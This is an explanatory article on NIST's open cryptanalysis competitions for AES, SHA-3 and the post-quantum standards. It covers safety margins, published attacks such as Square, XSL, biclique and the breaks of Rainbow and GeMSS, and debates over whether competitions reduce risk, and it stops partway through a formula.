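# Open cryptanalysis competitions: how public attack tested AES, SHA-3 and the post-quantum standards, and what it implies for verifying AI training

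## How an open cryptanalysis competition works

In an open cryptanalysis competition, a standards body publishes candidate algorithms, invites anyone to break them, and after several years standardises one or more that remain unbroken. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic scheme faster than its designers claim is possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the best-known competitions, using them to choose the encryption algorithm AES, the hash function SHA-3 and, since 2016, a group of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Their record is also relevant to the newer question of whether rival companies or states could trust cryptographic protocols to check each other's claims about how an AI model was trained.

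### What gets attacked, and what counts as a break

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone who holds the key can read it. AES is a block cipher, which means it scrambles the message 128 bits at a time. It repeats one scrambling step, called a cipher round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key. A hash function uses no key. It turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, and its designers try to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) lets two parties who have never met establish a shared secret key over a line that others can read. They then use that key with an ordinary cipher. A digital signature is a mark that the holder of a private key adds to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it.

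KEMs and signatures rest on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. Ciphers and hash functions rely more on repeated mixing, which designers can usually increase if they are worried about security.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A data centre with a million processors, each performing a billion operations a second, would take about five hours to perform 2^64 operations. It would take about 10^16 years to perform 2^128, which is several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

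These figures are less exact than they look. NIST required that breaking a post-quantum candidate take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key, which it estimates at 2^143 logic gates because each trial of a key takes thousands of gates. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) points out that the designers of Kyber-512, the smallest version of a KEM that NIST chose in 2022, estimated that the best attack would take 2^151 gates, but allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2^16 in either direction. The attack could therefore take as few as 2^135 gates, which is below NIST's minimum.

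A scheme counts as broken once a known attack beats its claimed security level, even if nobody could afford to run the attack. A practical break is one that somebody has run, or could run, on real equipment against the proposed parameters. There is a lot of room between the two, and the early AES candidates show it well. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, listed the attacks known by then:

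- Against DFC, researchers had an attack on a version cut down to six cipher rounds, which left the full cipher standing.
- FROG had a reported flaw that touched about one key in 2^30. Anyone attacking such a key needed about 2^56 operations.
- MAGENTA fell as a whole. An attacker with 2^33 known plaintexts (messages whose encrypted form the attacker also holds) could break it in 2^97 steps. That is two billion times less work than trying 2^128 keys, and it would still keep the imaginary data centre busy for five million years.

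None of these attacks threatened anyone's data. In 2022, an attack running on a laptop broke Rainbow, a signature scheme among the post-quantum finalists, in a little over two days.

All of this depends on attackers being able to read the design. Designers publish everything except the key, a rule that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy has captured the system. A widely used algorithm sits in millions of devices, and someone will eventually take one apart. If security depended on keeping the algorithm secret, users would then need years to replace it, rather than the moment it takes to change a key. Secrecy also keeps friendly attackers from examining the design. Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers, explained in Communications of the ACM's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* that trust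 in a scheme grows as many capable people spend a long time trying and failing to break it, and ideally describe their failed attempts in public. NIST required the AES algorithm to be "publicly disclosed" and royalty-free, whereas DES, the standard it replaced, was developed in a largely closed process in the 1970s.

### From the call to the standard

A competition starts with a discussion of what to ask for. NIST announced the AES effort in January 1997, took comments, held a workshop in April and issued the formal call in September. It wanted block ciphers that could handle 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. It would judge them first on security, then on licensing, speed and memory use, and then on flexibility and simplicity. Ten years later it reused the model for SHA-3, after Xiaoyun Wang and others had found attacks that cast doubt on the standard hash function SHA-1.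 NIST held two preparatory workshops and published a draft of the rules before issuing the SHA-3 call (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012, *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*).

A submission package must give outsiders enough information to implement the algorithm and attack it. According to NIST, the package for Rijndael, the cipher by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen that became AES, included a specification, supporting documents, reference code in C, test values and statements about patents. Submitters also state how secure they claim the algorithm is, so that others can tell whether an attack has disproved the claim. Some teams add challenge instances, which are small versions of the scheme that attackers can hope to solve, so that progress is visible before the full version is in danger. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) describes a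 stricter rule at CAESAR, a contest Bernstein organised for authenticated ciphers, which hide the message and detect tampering. Designers had to explain how someone could have hidden a weakness in their cipher and declare that they had not done so.

NIST then rejects incomplete or unsuitable entries (it received 64 for SHA-3 and accepted 51) and opens the first round. Researchers post attacks to a public mailing list, submit written comments and present papers at conferences held for the purpose. The first AES round drew only 28 conference papers and 56 sets of comments on 15 candidates. The second round, with five candidates left, drew 37 papers and 136 sets of comments, according to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000).

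At the end of a competition round, NIST's staff read all this and cut the list. In 1999 they first cut the AES candidates on security. Five of the 15 had major attacks against them and were also among the slowest, so dropping them was easy. Choosing among the other ten took judgement. The staff had considered using a numerical score but gave up the idea, partly because nobody had submitted any security analysis of some candidates. An unbroken candidate at that stage might have withstood strong attackers, or few people might have tried to break it.

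Teams whose designs survive a round may make small changes, called tweaks, before the next one. IBM altered its cipher MARS to fit better into smart cards. In the SHA-3 contest, the Grøstl and Skein teams made larger changes to answer attacks on earlier versions. The drawback of tweaks is that cryptanalysis of the old version may not apply to the new one, although Chang and colleagues judged that most of it did for Grøstl and Skein.

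NIST chose a single algorithm for AES, with no backup. Some commenters had wanted a backup in case of a later attack. Vendors objected that customers would then demand both algorithms in every product, and NIST's team added that nobody could predict whether a future attack would also work on the backup. NIST published a draft standard in February 2001, took comments for 90 days and issued the final version that November. For SHA-3, going from the choice of algorithm to the final standard took almost three years.

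| Stage | AES | Candidates | SHA-3 | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan announced | 2 January 1997 | – | 23 January 2007 | – |
| Formal call | 12 September 1997 | – | 2 November 2007 | – |
| First-round candidates named | 20 August 1998 | 15 | 10 December 2008 | 51 |
| Intermediate cut | none | – | 24 July 2009 | 14 |
| Finalists named | August 1999 | 5 | 9 December 2010 | 5 |
| Winner announced | 2 October 2000 | 1 (Rijndael) | 2 October 2012 | 1 (Keccak) |
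| Final standard | 26 November 2001 | FIPS 197 | 4 August 2015 | FIPS 202 |

The post-quantum process follows the same steps for KEMs and signatures. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, accepted 69 in 2017, and in May 2026 advanced nine additional signature schemes to a third round, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*.

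Other bodies have run contests too. NESSIE, a European Union project of 2000 to 2003, selected 17 algorithms of several kinds. eSTREAM (2005 to 2008) narrowed 34 stream ciphers, which encrypt a message as a continuous flow, to a portfolio of eight, and removed one five months later because someone had broken it. CAESAR (2014 to 2019) narrowed 56 authenticated ciphers to six. NIST's own contest for lightweight cryptography, meant for very small devices, ran from 2019 to 2023 and chose Ascon.

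### Who attacks, and why

Rival contestants have the most obvious motive to attack a submission. Bruce Schneier, whose teams reached the finals of both the AES and the SHA-3 contests, likened them to demolition derbies in IEEE Security & Privacy's *NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* (2022), because everyone enters an algorithm and spends a few years attacking everyone else's. Academics without an entry take part because breaking a finalist makes a good paper. Failed attempts usually make poor ones, so the public record of who examined which algorithms, and how hard, is probably thin. A smaller group takes part for money, when designers offer prizes for solving their challenge instances.

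Intelligence agencies employ many cryptanalysts and have the least reason to share what they find. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did contribute hardware performance studies of the finalists to the AES contest. In 2022 a unit of the Israel Defense Forces published attacks that weakened three post-quantum finalists, Kyber, Saber and Dilithium. Schneier, in his IEEE Security & Privacy column, called this the first time a national intelligence organisation had published a cryptanalytic result in the open literature. If an agency finds a break and keeps it secret, the contest's public record will not show it.

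### Whether competitions lower the risk

The usual argument for competitions is that they concentrate scarce expertise. NIST (2016), in its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, called them "an especially powerful vehicle" for working with researchers around the world, but conceded that they take a lot of time and resources. Lily Chen, who manages NIST's cryptographic technology group, told Communications of the ACM that few people understand both the mathematics and the cryptography well enough to attack post-quantum schemes. As the list of candidates shrinks, those few people focus on the same targets. Schneier saw even the late break of Rainbow as a point in favour of competitions, because the attack came before NIST had standardised anything.

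Bernstein, who entered his cipher Salsa20 in eSTREAM and later ran CAESAR, objects that people assume, without checking, that competitions reduce risk, when they could increase it in several ways. He doesn't reject competitions, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one.

Bernstein discusses speed at the greatest length. A jury has to rank schemes that nobody has broken, and it can measure their speed. But the fastest version of a design tends to be its weakest, with the shortest key or the fewest cipher rounds. Submitters have also learned from past contests that a generous safety margin can get a design dismissed as slow. The measurements can be poor too. During the AES contest, Eli Biham, a designer of the rival cipher Serpent, reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles per block on a Pentium. Schneier and his colleagues, who had also entered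 a rival, reported 320. Bernstein thinks the most likely explanation is that one program was better written than the other.

He also doubts that a competition increases the analysis each scheme receives, because it attracts cryptanalysts but also leads people to design dozens of new schemes. NIST named the five AES finalists, closed final comments nine months later, and announced its decision five months after that. The NESSIE experts considered the effort spent on the finalists' security "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES.

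Then there are the flaws that surface only after the contest. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a scheme within M months of its publication, and p(∞) the probability that somebody ever does. If the jury picks at random among the schemes still unbroken after 36 months, the winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein illustrates this with made-up figures. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 are broken within 36 months and 10 more by month 180. The winner is therefore breakable with probability at least 10/900, or a little over 1%. He finds it odd that cryptographers who worry about a 2^−64 chance of a weak key seem relaxed about this. Picking the fastest survivor could be worse than picking at random if fast schemes are more likely to have flaws that take years to find. He leaves that question to future data.

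He also worries that an agency that wants a weak standard can enter through consultants who deny the connection. Academic cryptographers, he adds, depend on publications for their careers, and these come from proposing new schemes and breaking old ones, so a cipher that works for decades gives them little to write about. This last worry seems the most speculative, because he argues it from incentives alone, without evidence that anyone has preferred a weaker design for that reason.

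Neither side has measurements that would settle whether competitions raise or lower risk. In 2023 Bernstein found no quantitative study of the question, and his own work compared ways of selecting schemes within one competition. The argument about concentrated expertise looks more convincing for SHA-3 than for AES, because the SHA-3 finalists had been under public attack for nearly four years when NIST chose, and the AES finalists for little more than two. Even so, Chang and colleagues judged that JH, one of the five SHA-3 finalists, had received relatively shallow cryptanalysis.

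## Safety margins and the choice of Rijndael and Keccak

When NIST chose the AES algorithm in 2000, nobody had an attack on any of the five finalists. Cryptanalysts compare such ciphers by weakening them. They cut a cipher down to a few cipher rounds, break that version, and then restore the missing rounds one at a time to see how long the attack keeps working. The safety margin is the share of the cipher that the attack never reaches:

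margin = (total cipher rounds − cipher rounds broken) / total cipher rounds

A cipher with ten cipher rounds and an attack on seven of them has a margin of 30%.

### From four cipher rounds to seven

Daemen and Rijmen published the first attack on a shortened Rijndael in their own submission. It is called the Square attack, after Rijndael's predecessor. The attacker gets the owner of the key to encrypt 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values. After three cipher rounds, the XOR of the 256 values at any byte position (their sum without carrying) is always zero. In well-scrambled data it would be zero about one time in 256.

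To break four cipher rounds, the attacker guesses one byte of the final round key, undoes the last round for that byte, and checks whether the sum is zero. Nearly all wrong guesses fail, and a second batch of 256 messages eliminates most of the rest. According to Nechvatal and colleagues, the attack takes about 2^9 messages and 2^9 operations.

Each additional cipher round forces the attacker to guess more key bytes at once to see the pattern. The attack takes 2^40 operations on five cipher rounds and 2^72 on six. Other researchers then reduced the six-round figure to 2^44 by organising the sums better. Their attack on seven cipher rounds with a 128-bit key takes 2^120 operations and requires the encryptions of more than 99% of all possible 128-bit blocks, which would already let an attacker decrypt almost any block without the key.

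### How NIST graded the five finalists

The table applies the formula to the attacks that Nechvatal and colleagues listed in 2000. The grades are NIST's.

| Finalist | Cipher rounds | Most attacked by 2000 | Margin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core, 16 mixing | 11 core, with the mixing removed | 31% of the core | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 25% | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | 30% | Adequate |
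| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | 36% | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 72% | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 62.5% | High |

The percentages depend on how the rounds are counted. MARS has 16 simpler mixing rounds in addition to its 16 core rounds. If the mixing rounds stay in place, the best attack covers only 5 of the core rounds, and the core's margin rises from 31% to 69%. NIST graded MARS "high" however the rounds were counted, although it graded Rijndael "adequate" for a margin of almost exactly 31%. The staff said they used the counts only as a first approximation and declined to reduce the safety margin to a single number.

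The attacks also differ a good deal. The attack on nine cipher rounds of Serpent works only with 256-bit keys, and the best attack with 128-bit keys reached six. The margins of 62.5% for Twofish and 36% for Rijndael with 256-bit keys come from attacks in which the attacker sees messages encrypted under several related keys. Without related keys, the best attack on that version of Rijndael covered eight cipher rounds. The attack on Twofish also came from its own team. NIST knew of no outside attack on Twofish that only removed cipher rounds, so its large margin may partly reflect a lack of interest. Rijndael was simpler, and anyone who wanted to attack it could start from the Square attack.

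A cipher with fewer rounds is a different cipher, and a design can be weak with nine rounds but secure with ten. NIST still thought it prudent to look at safety margins, because cryptanalysts normally build new attacks by extending old ones. The measure came from a proposal by Biham, whose own cipher, Serpent, does best on it.

### Why Rijndael won with a smaller margin

NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough, but admitted that judging how secure each one was is "largely guesswork", as with any unbroken cipher. The choice therefore depended on speed, memory and flexibility, and Rijndael did well in almost all of these comparisons. In one smart-card study, it needed 66 bytes of working memory and 35,000 processor cycles to set up a key and encrypt a block, while Serpent needed 164 bytes and 219,000 cycles. Rijndael was also among the easiest to protect against attackers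 who measure a chip's timing or power use. With one such protection, it took about 14,000 cycles per block, compared with about 37,000 for Twofish, the next fastest finalist.

Some commenters wanted NIST to pick Rijndael but give it more rounds, for example twice the number that anyone had broken, which would have meant 14 for 128-bit keys. NIST refused, partly because it would have had to redo or estimate the performance results, and partly because the commenters disagreed about how many rounds to add. Daemen and Rijmen considered their margin sufficient and had not asked for more.

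The refusal mattered because encryption time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cipher rounds. One study of programs written in C measured 362 cycles per block for Rijndael with ten rounds, 503 with 14, and 953 for Serpent. To match Serpent's safety margin of 72%, Rijndael would have needed 25 rounds and about 900 cycles per block. On that machine, nearly all of Rijndael's speed advantage over Serpent came from its smaller safety margin. In a study on small 8-bit processors, however, Rijndael was 13 times as fast as Serpent, and no plausible number of extra rounds would have closed that gap.

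### What became of the objections

Critics of Rijndael worried about its mathematics at least as much as its margin. Its only non-linear step is a substitution table, the S-box, which replaces each byte with another. Daemen and Rijmen derived the table from a short formula. Written as a polynomial, the table has nine terms, while a random table would have about 250. One commenter asked what would happen if the formula for several rounds were also short. If five rounds took only a million terms, an attacker could write two formulas for the middle of the cipher, one working forward from the message and one working backward from the encrypted text. Setting them equal would give linear equations that the attacker could solve with about two million known messages.

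In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk turned this kind of worry into a claimed attack, called XSL. They wrote the search for an AES-128 key as 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknown bits. XSL multiplies each equation by terms from the others to produce many more equations, treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, and solves the result as a linear system. They estimated that it might break Serpent with 256-bit keys and perhaps AES-256. The number of equations grows only in proportion to the number of cipher rounds, so if the attack had worked, even a large margin like Serpent's would have given little protection. But XSL works only if enough of the new equations are independent, and Don Coppersmith, a designer of both DES and MARS, objected that Courtois and Pieprzyk had counted too many as independent. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent showed that XSL does not work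 as described, and nobody has since made an algebraic attack on full AES work.

A less famous complaint turned out to be better founded. Rijndael's key schedule, which expands the key into a separate subkey for each cipher round, mixes rather slowly. Researchers told NIST in 2000 that this worried them, and they used it to attack 9 of the 14 rounds of the 256-bit version. The attack needed 2^224 operations and messages encrypted under 256 related keys, which are unknown to the attacker but differ in ways the attacker has chosen. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked all 14 rounds with four related keys and about 2^99.5 operations. They also attacked all 12 rounds of AES-192 with about 2^176 operations.

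A 36% margin against related-key attacks disappeared in nine years. The practical damage was small, because well-designed systems pick their keys at random and never give an attacker related ones. The result matters more for hash functions built from AES-256, where the attacker may control the input that serves as the key. It also left AES-256 weaker than AES-128 in this one respect, since nobody has found a related-key attack on full AES-128. Schneier suggested at the time that AES-128 should have 16 cipher rounds and AES-256 should have 28, but NIST did not change the numbers.

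In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger attacked full AES with a single key. Their biclique attack sorts the possible keys into groups that share part of the computation, so testing each key takes less work than a full encryption. It recovers an AES-128 key in about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128, and an AES-256 key in about 2^254.4. AES is therefore broken in the strict sense, and the formula gives it a margin of zero. Few cryptographers count it that way, because the attacker still has to work through every key and reduces the work only by a factor of about four.

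Excluding biclique attacks, the best attacks on AES-128 still reach only seven rounds, as they did in 2000, but they now need far fewer operations. The current record is a modest speed-up that an Anthropic AI system found in 2026 on an attack from 2013. In theory it takes about 2^89 operations, compared with 2^120 in 2000, but it also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The imaginary data centre with a million processors would need more than a billion years to encrypt that many messages, even at one encryption per operation. NIST promised in 2000 to re-evaluate the standard every five years. AES later became the first standard to go through NIST's new procedure for reviewing cryptographic publications, in *Review of the AES*.

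### The SHA-3 finalists

Twelve years after choosing Rijndael, NIST applied the same measure, the safety margin, to hash functions. Chang and colleagues defined it as the fraction of a function's rounds not yet broken by collision attacks, which look for two inputs with the same output. They also graded how deeply people had analysed each design.

| Function | Cipher rounds | Attacked by 2012 | Margin | Depth of analysis |
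|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | 14 | 4 | 71% | High |
| Grøstl | 10 | 6 | 40% | Very high |
| JH | 42 | 26 | 38% | Low |
| Keccak | 24 | 5 | 79% | Medium |
| Skein | 72 | 32 | 56% | High |
| SHA-2 (the existing standard) | 64 | 24 | 62% | Medium |

The last column shows how much analysis each finalist received, because a margin means little if few people have tried to reduce it. JH had the smallest margin and the least analysis. Grøstl's 40% margin is harder to interpret, because Grøstl had survived the most thorough examination of the five. NIST said it would hesitate to choose either JH or Grøstl without adding cipher rounds, and both were already slow in software.

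Keccak's 79% makes it look slightly better than it should next to the other four finalists. The attack on Keccak works on the complete hash function, while the attacks on the others target an internal component and let the attacker choose values that the real function fixes, which makes it easier to get through more cipher rounds. However, the attack on five cipher rounds of Keccak is only a near collision, in which two fingerprints agree in almost every bit, and full collisions had reached only four.

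Keccak would look weak if every known flaw counted against it. Researchers had found a way to distinguish all 24 rounds of its permutation from a random one in 2^1579 operations. No hash of 512 bits or fewer is meant to provide security close to that level, so NIST set the result aside, much as cryptographers have done with biclique attacks on AES. An earlier attack of the same kind, which needed fewer operations, had already led Keccak's designers to raise the number of rounds from 18 to 24.

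Keccak's safety margin was only one of the reasons it won. In hardware it processed more data for its chip area than its rivals, and in software it performed about as well as SHA-2. Its design also had almost nothing in common with SHA-2's. BLAKE and Skein relied on integer addition, bit rotation and XOR, as SHA-2 did, so a future technique for breaking SHA-2 seemed more likely to work on them than on Keccak. Choosing Keccak therefore gave NIST something close to a backup for SHA-2, though it had declined to name one for AES.

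Since then, attacks have advanced by roughly one cipher round. In 2022 Jian Guo and colleagues described a collision attack on six cipher rounds of SHAKE128, a variant in the final standard, that needs only slightly less computation than a generic search. The attack does not reach the other 18 of SHAKE128's 24 rounds, which leaves a margin of 75%.

### The sponge and the capacity dispute

The 2013 dispute over Keccak was about its capacity, a setting that comes from the way Keccak handles long messages. Its number of rounds was never as controversial.

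Keccak divides its 1,600-bit internal state into a rate of r bits and a capacity of c bits. It takes in the message r bits at a time, XORs each block into the rate, and scrambles the whole state with 24 rounds before taking the next block. When the message ends, it reads the fingerprint from the rate. It never adds message bits directly to the capacity or outputs capacity bits directly. Designers call this a sponge because it absorbs the input and then squeezes out the output.

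An attacker can exploit this if two different messages leave the same value in the capacity. The rate parts will probably still differ, but the attacker can choose the next block of each message to cancel the difference. The two states are then identical, so adding the same ending to both messages gives the same fingerprint. A set of k messages contains about k²/2 pairs, and each pair agrees in all c bits of the capacity with probability 2^−c, so a match becomes likely when k is around 2^(c/2). A capacity of c bits therefore gives about c/2 bits of security. The same limit applies to finding an input that produces a given fingerprint (a preimage), because the attacker can run the scrambling step forward from the start and backward from the target until two capacity values match.

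A larger capacity makes Keccak slower, because it leaves fewer bits for the message. Its designers had set the capacity at twice the length of the fingerprint, which protects against preimage attacks as well as any hash function can. For a 512-bit fingerprint that meant c = 1,024, and each run of the 24 rounds took in only 576 bits of message. The designers thought this excessive. Chang and colleagues noted that the designers also offered an all-purpose version with c = 576, arguing that nobody could carry out the 2^288 operations needed to exploit the smaller capacity.

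In 2013 NIST proposed to go further in that direction, with c = 256 for the two shorter fingerprint lengths and c = 512 for the two longer ones. The 256-bit function would have become about 24% faster and the 512-bit function about 89% faster, if speed is proportional to the rate. Their collision resistance would have stayed at 128 and 256 bits, but their preimage resistance would have fallen to the same levels, half of what the competition had required.

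Keccak's designers supported the plan, but it was very badly timed because Edward Snowden's disclosures that summer had made people suspicious of any change NIST made to a cipher standard. Critics saw a government body weakening the winner after the public had finished attacking it. Schneier thought the change was made in good faith and gave a better balance of speed and security, but he still urged NIST to drop it because people would not trust the result. In November 2013 NIST agreed to restore the original capacities for the four fixed-length functions, and the final 2015 standard uses them.

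NIST had the better mathematical case. An attack that takes 2^128 operations is infeasible, and the c/2 rule made the effect of the change easy to calculate. The final standard includes the two disputed capacities in SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which produce fingerprints of any length and are named for their security levels. Users objected to finding a lower figure in the function they thought had won, but they could accept it when NIST offered it openly as a separate choice.

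### Are the margins too large?

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, one of BLAKE's designers, argued in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that the standards waste time and energy on unnecessary rounds. Designers choose the number of rounds when they know least about a new algorithm, and standards bodies hardly ever reduce it after years of failed attacks. He also considered attacks needing 2^100 or more operations irrelevant to real security. He proposed 9 rounds for AES-128 and 11 for AES-256, which would make them about 1.1 and 1.3 times as fast, and 10 instead of 24 for SHA-3, which would make it 2.4 times as fast.

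Others had reached similar conclusions. In 2016 Keccak's designers published KangarooTwelve, a faster variant with 12 rounds. In 2020 Aumasson and three colleagues released BLAKE3, which has 7 rounds instead of its predecessor's 10.

One reply is that a standard has to last for decades in chips that nobody can update, so a cipher round that is easy to remove may be impossible to restore. Another is that removing rounds often saves too little to notice, since encryption rarely takes much of a computer's time. A third is that attacks only get better, which Chang and colleagues called a truism.

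The record since 2000 partly supports both sides. Ordinary attacks on AES-128 have not gained a round in 26 years, as Aumasson would expect, but related-key attacks on AES-256 went from 9 rounds to all 14 in less than ten years. His case looks strong for SHA-3, where a ten-round version would be much faster and still have four rounds more than the best collision attack reaches. It looks weak for AES-128, where removing one round would save about a tenth of the time but take away a third of the three-round margin.

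### Why public-key schemes have no such margin

Designers can add rounds to a cipher because the rounds don't need any mathematical meaning. Each one obscures the attacker's pattern a little more, and the holder of the key can run them backwards. KEMs and signatures can't be strengthened this way, because the private key gives its owner a shortcut through a particular mathematical problem, and adding arbitrary scrambling would destroy that shortcut too.

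Designers of public-key schemes can make the underlying problem bigger. The security of RSA, an older public-key system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. The largest RSA challenge number factored by 2020 was 829 bits long, and ordinary RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. That gap is a safety margin only against the best known factoring method. Small and large instances have the same structure, so a new method that exploits it can make every size easier to solve at once. With AES, an attacker who improves on a seven-round attack still has to get through the eighth round, and everyone can see that progress. Public-key schemes have no equivalent of the eighth round, and solving larger challenge instances with the old method gives no warning of a new one.

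## How candidates were eliminated in the post-quantum competitions

The post-quantum competition was for KEMs and signatures, and almost none of its candidates could gain a safety margin by adding cipher rounds. NIST accepted 69 of them in 2017, and by late 2023 researchers had broken nearly half in their original form. Most candidates belonged to one of five families, depending on the problem an attacker has to solve:

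- Lattice-based schemes hide a secret point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position.
- Code-based schemes add deliberate errors to a message written in an error-correcting code. Only someone who knows the code's secret structure can easily remove them.
- Multivariate schemes rely on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns.
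- Symmetric-based signatures depend only on the strength of a hash function or a cipher.
- Isogeny-based schemes hide a secret map between two elliptic curves.

### From 82 submissions to five algorithms

The counts up to 2022 come from *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
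| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted for the first competition round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second competition round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third competition round | 15 (7 finalists, 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Selected for standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Carried into a fourth competition round | 4 |
| August 2024 | Standards published | 3 |
| March 2025 | Added as a backup | 1 (HQC) |

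The first 13 candidates eliminated did not meet the formal requirements. After that, attacks led to many of the eliminations. NIST published the submissions in December 2017, and researchers posted attacks on HK17, Lepton and McNie before the end of the month. An attacker could forge a WalnutDSA signature in under a second, and could read messages encrypted with SRTPI faster than the intended recipient. Bernstein lists 21 submissions broken by the end of the first round, although he gives the number as 20 elsewhere in the same paper. The 21 are 30% of the submissions that met the formal requirements, which is close to the share of AES candidates with major attacks at the same stage (five out of 15).

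Of the 48 unbroken submissions, NIST kept 28 and let the teams merge seven of those into three. It also admitted two candidates derived from broken submissions. One was a repaired version of the signature scheme Picnic. The other was Round5, which combined the submission Round2 with parts of HILA5 that the attack on it had not affected. *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019) lists the resulting 26 candidates, nine of which were signatures.

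NIST's reasons for passing over the other 20 are less clear. Round2 continued as part of Round5. NIST called three others too inefficient: the signature scheme DualModeMS and two versions of RSA with enormous keys. Bernstein complains that NIST never explained the rest, and that its reasons for rejecting one of them, BIG QUAKE, emerged only through a freedom-of-information case. Some were probably redundant, since Gravity-SPHINCS closely resembled SPHINCS+, which NIST kept, and QC-MDPC resembled BIKE.

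Eleven candidates left the competition in July 2020. Researchers had broken the code-based schemes ROLLO, RQC and LEDAcrypt earlier that year. LUOV, a multivariate signature scheme, had suffered serious attacks, including one by Jintai Ding and colleagues that forged a signature in under 210 minutes. Some attacks worked on the revised versions of MQDSS and qTESLA but not on the originals, which shows that tweaks can weaken a scheme. NTS-KEM merged with Classic McEliece. The other four, LAC, NewHope, Round5 and Three Bears, were lattice-based KEMs. There were many candidates of that type, and NIST preferred Kyber, NTRU and Saber.

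Two years later NIST selected Kyber as its KEM and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ as signature schemes. It dropped seven candidates, but attacks had broken only two of them, Rainbow and GeMSS. NIST chose SPHINCS+ over Picnic. The other four, FrodoKEM, NTRU, NTRU Prime and Saber, were lattice-based rivals of Kyber. NIST was also confident in the security of NTRU and Saber, and considered Kyber's hardness assumption only marginally more convincing than theirs.

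In August 2024 NIST published standards based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. In May 2026 the list of signature standards in Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) still did not include one based on Falcon.

Four KEMs had meanwhile advanced to the fourth round. Researchers broke SIKE within weeks. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, a code-based scheme, as a backup for Kyber, which uses a structured lattice (one with extra algebraic symmetry that makes keys shorter and operations faster). BIKE was similar to HQC, but NIST had less confidence in the estimates of how often its decryption fails. Classic McEliece has very large public keys, and NIST put it aside while ISO, another standards body, worked on it. One argument against a backup for AES had been that the same attack might work on both algorithms. This is less of a concern for HQC and Kyber because they are based on different mathematical problems.

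### How Rainbow and GeMSS fell

Rainbow, published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. It was a more compact version of an older multivariate scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). A UOV public key is a list of quadratic polynomials, and signing a message means finding inputs that make the polynomials equal the message's hash. The signer knows a secret subspace of inputs on which every polynomial is zero, and can use it to reduce the problem to linear equations. Without the subspace, an attacker has to solve the quadratic equations. Rainbow used this method in two layers, with a smaller secret subspace nested inside a larger one.

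In 2022 Ward Beullens found that the layers made the scheme easier to attack. The smallest parameters in the second competition round had 64 polynomials in 96 variables. A forger who fixes 32 of the variables still has to solve 64 quadratic equations in 64 unknowns, which is infeasible. Beullens started from a random input and derived 64 linear equations from it. Because of the layers, there is about a 1 in 16 chance that some vector in the inner secret subspace satisfies all of them. The linear equations reduce the 96 unknowns to 32, and the vector must also make all 64 quadratic polynomials zero. The attacker therefore has to solve 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, which is much easier than solving them in 64. If there is no solution, the attacker tries another random input. Once the attacker has one vector from the inner subspace, recovering the rest of the private key takes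 little extra work.

The attack on Rainbow took 53 hours on average on a standard laptop. Its designers could have chosen larger parameters, but Rainbow would then have had little advantage over plain UOV, which has no second layer to exploit.

GeMSS was an alternate rather than a finalist, and its end was less clear-cut. The signer's secret is a polynomial in one variable over a very large number system, with a degree low enough that the signer can solve it. Written out in bits, it becomes a system of quadratic equations that looks random. GeMSS added extra variables and removed some equations to disguise the polynomial further. In 2021 Chengdong Tao, Albrecht Petzoldt and Ding showed that these additions barely slow an attacker. With n and v as the numbers of ordinary and extra variables, and d growing with the logarithm of the polynomial's degree, the attack takes roughly N^ω operations,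 where

N = (n + v)² · C(2d + 2, d) + (n + v) · C(2d + 2, d)²

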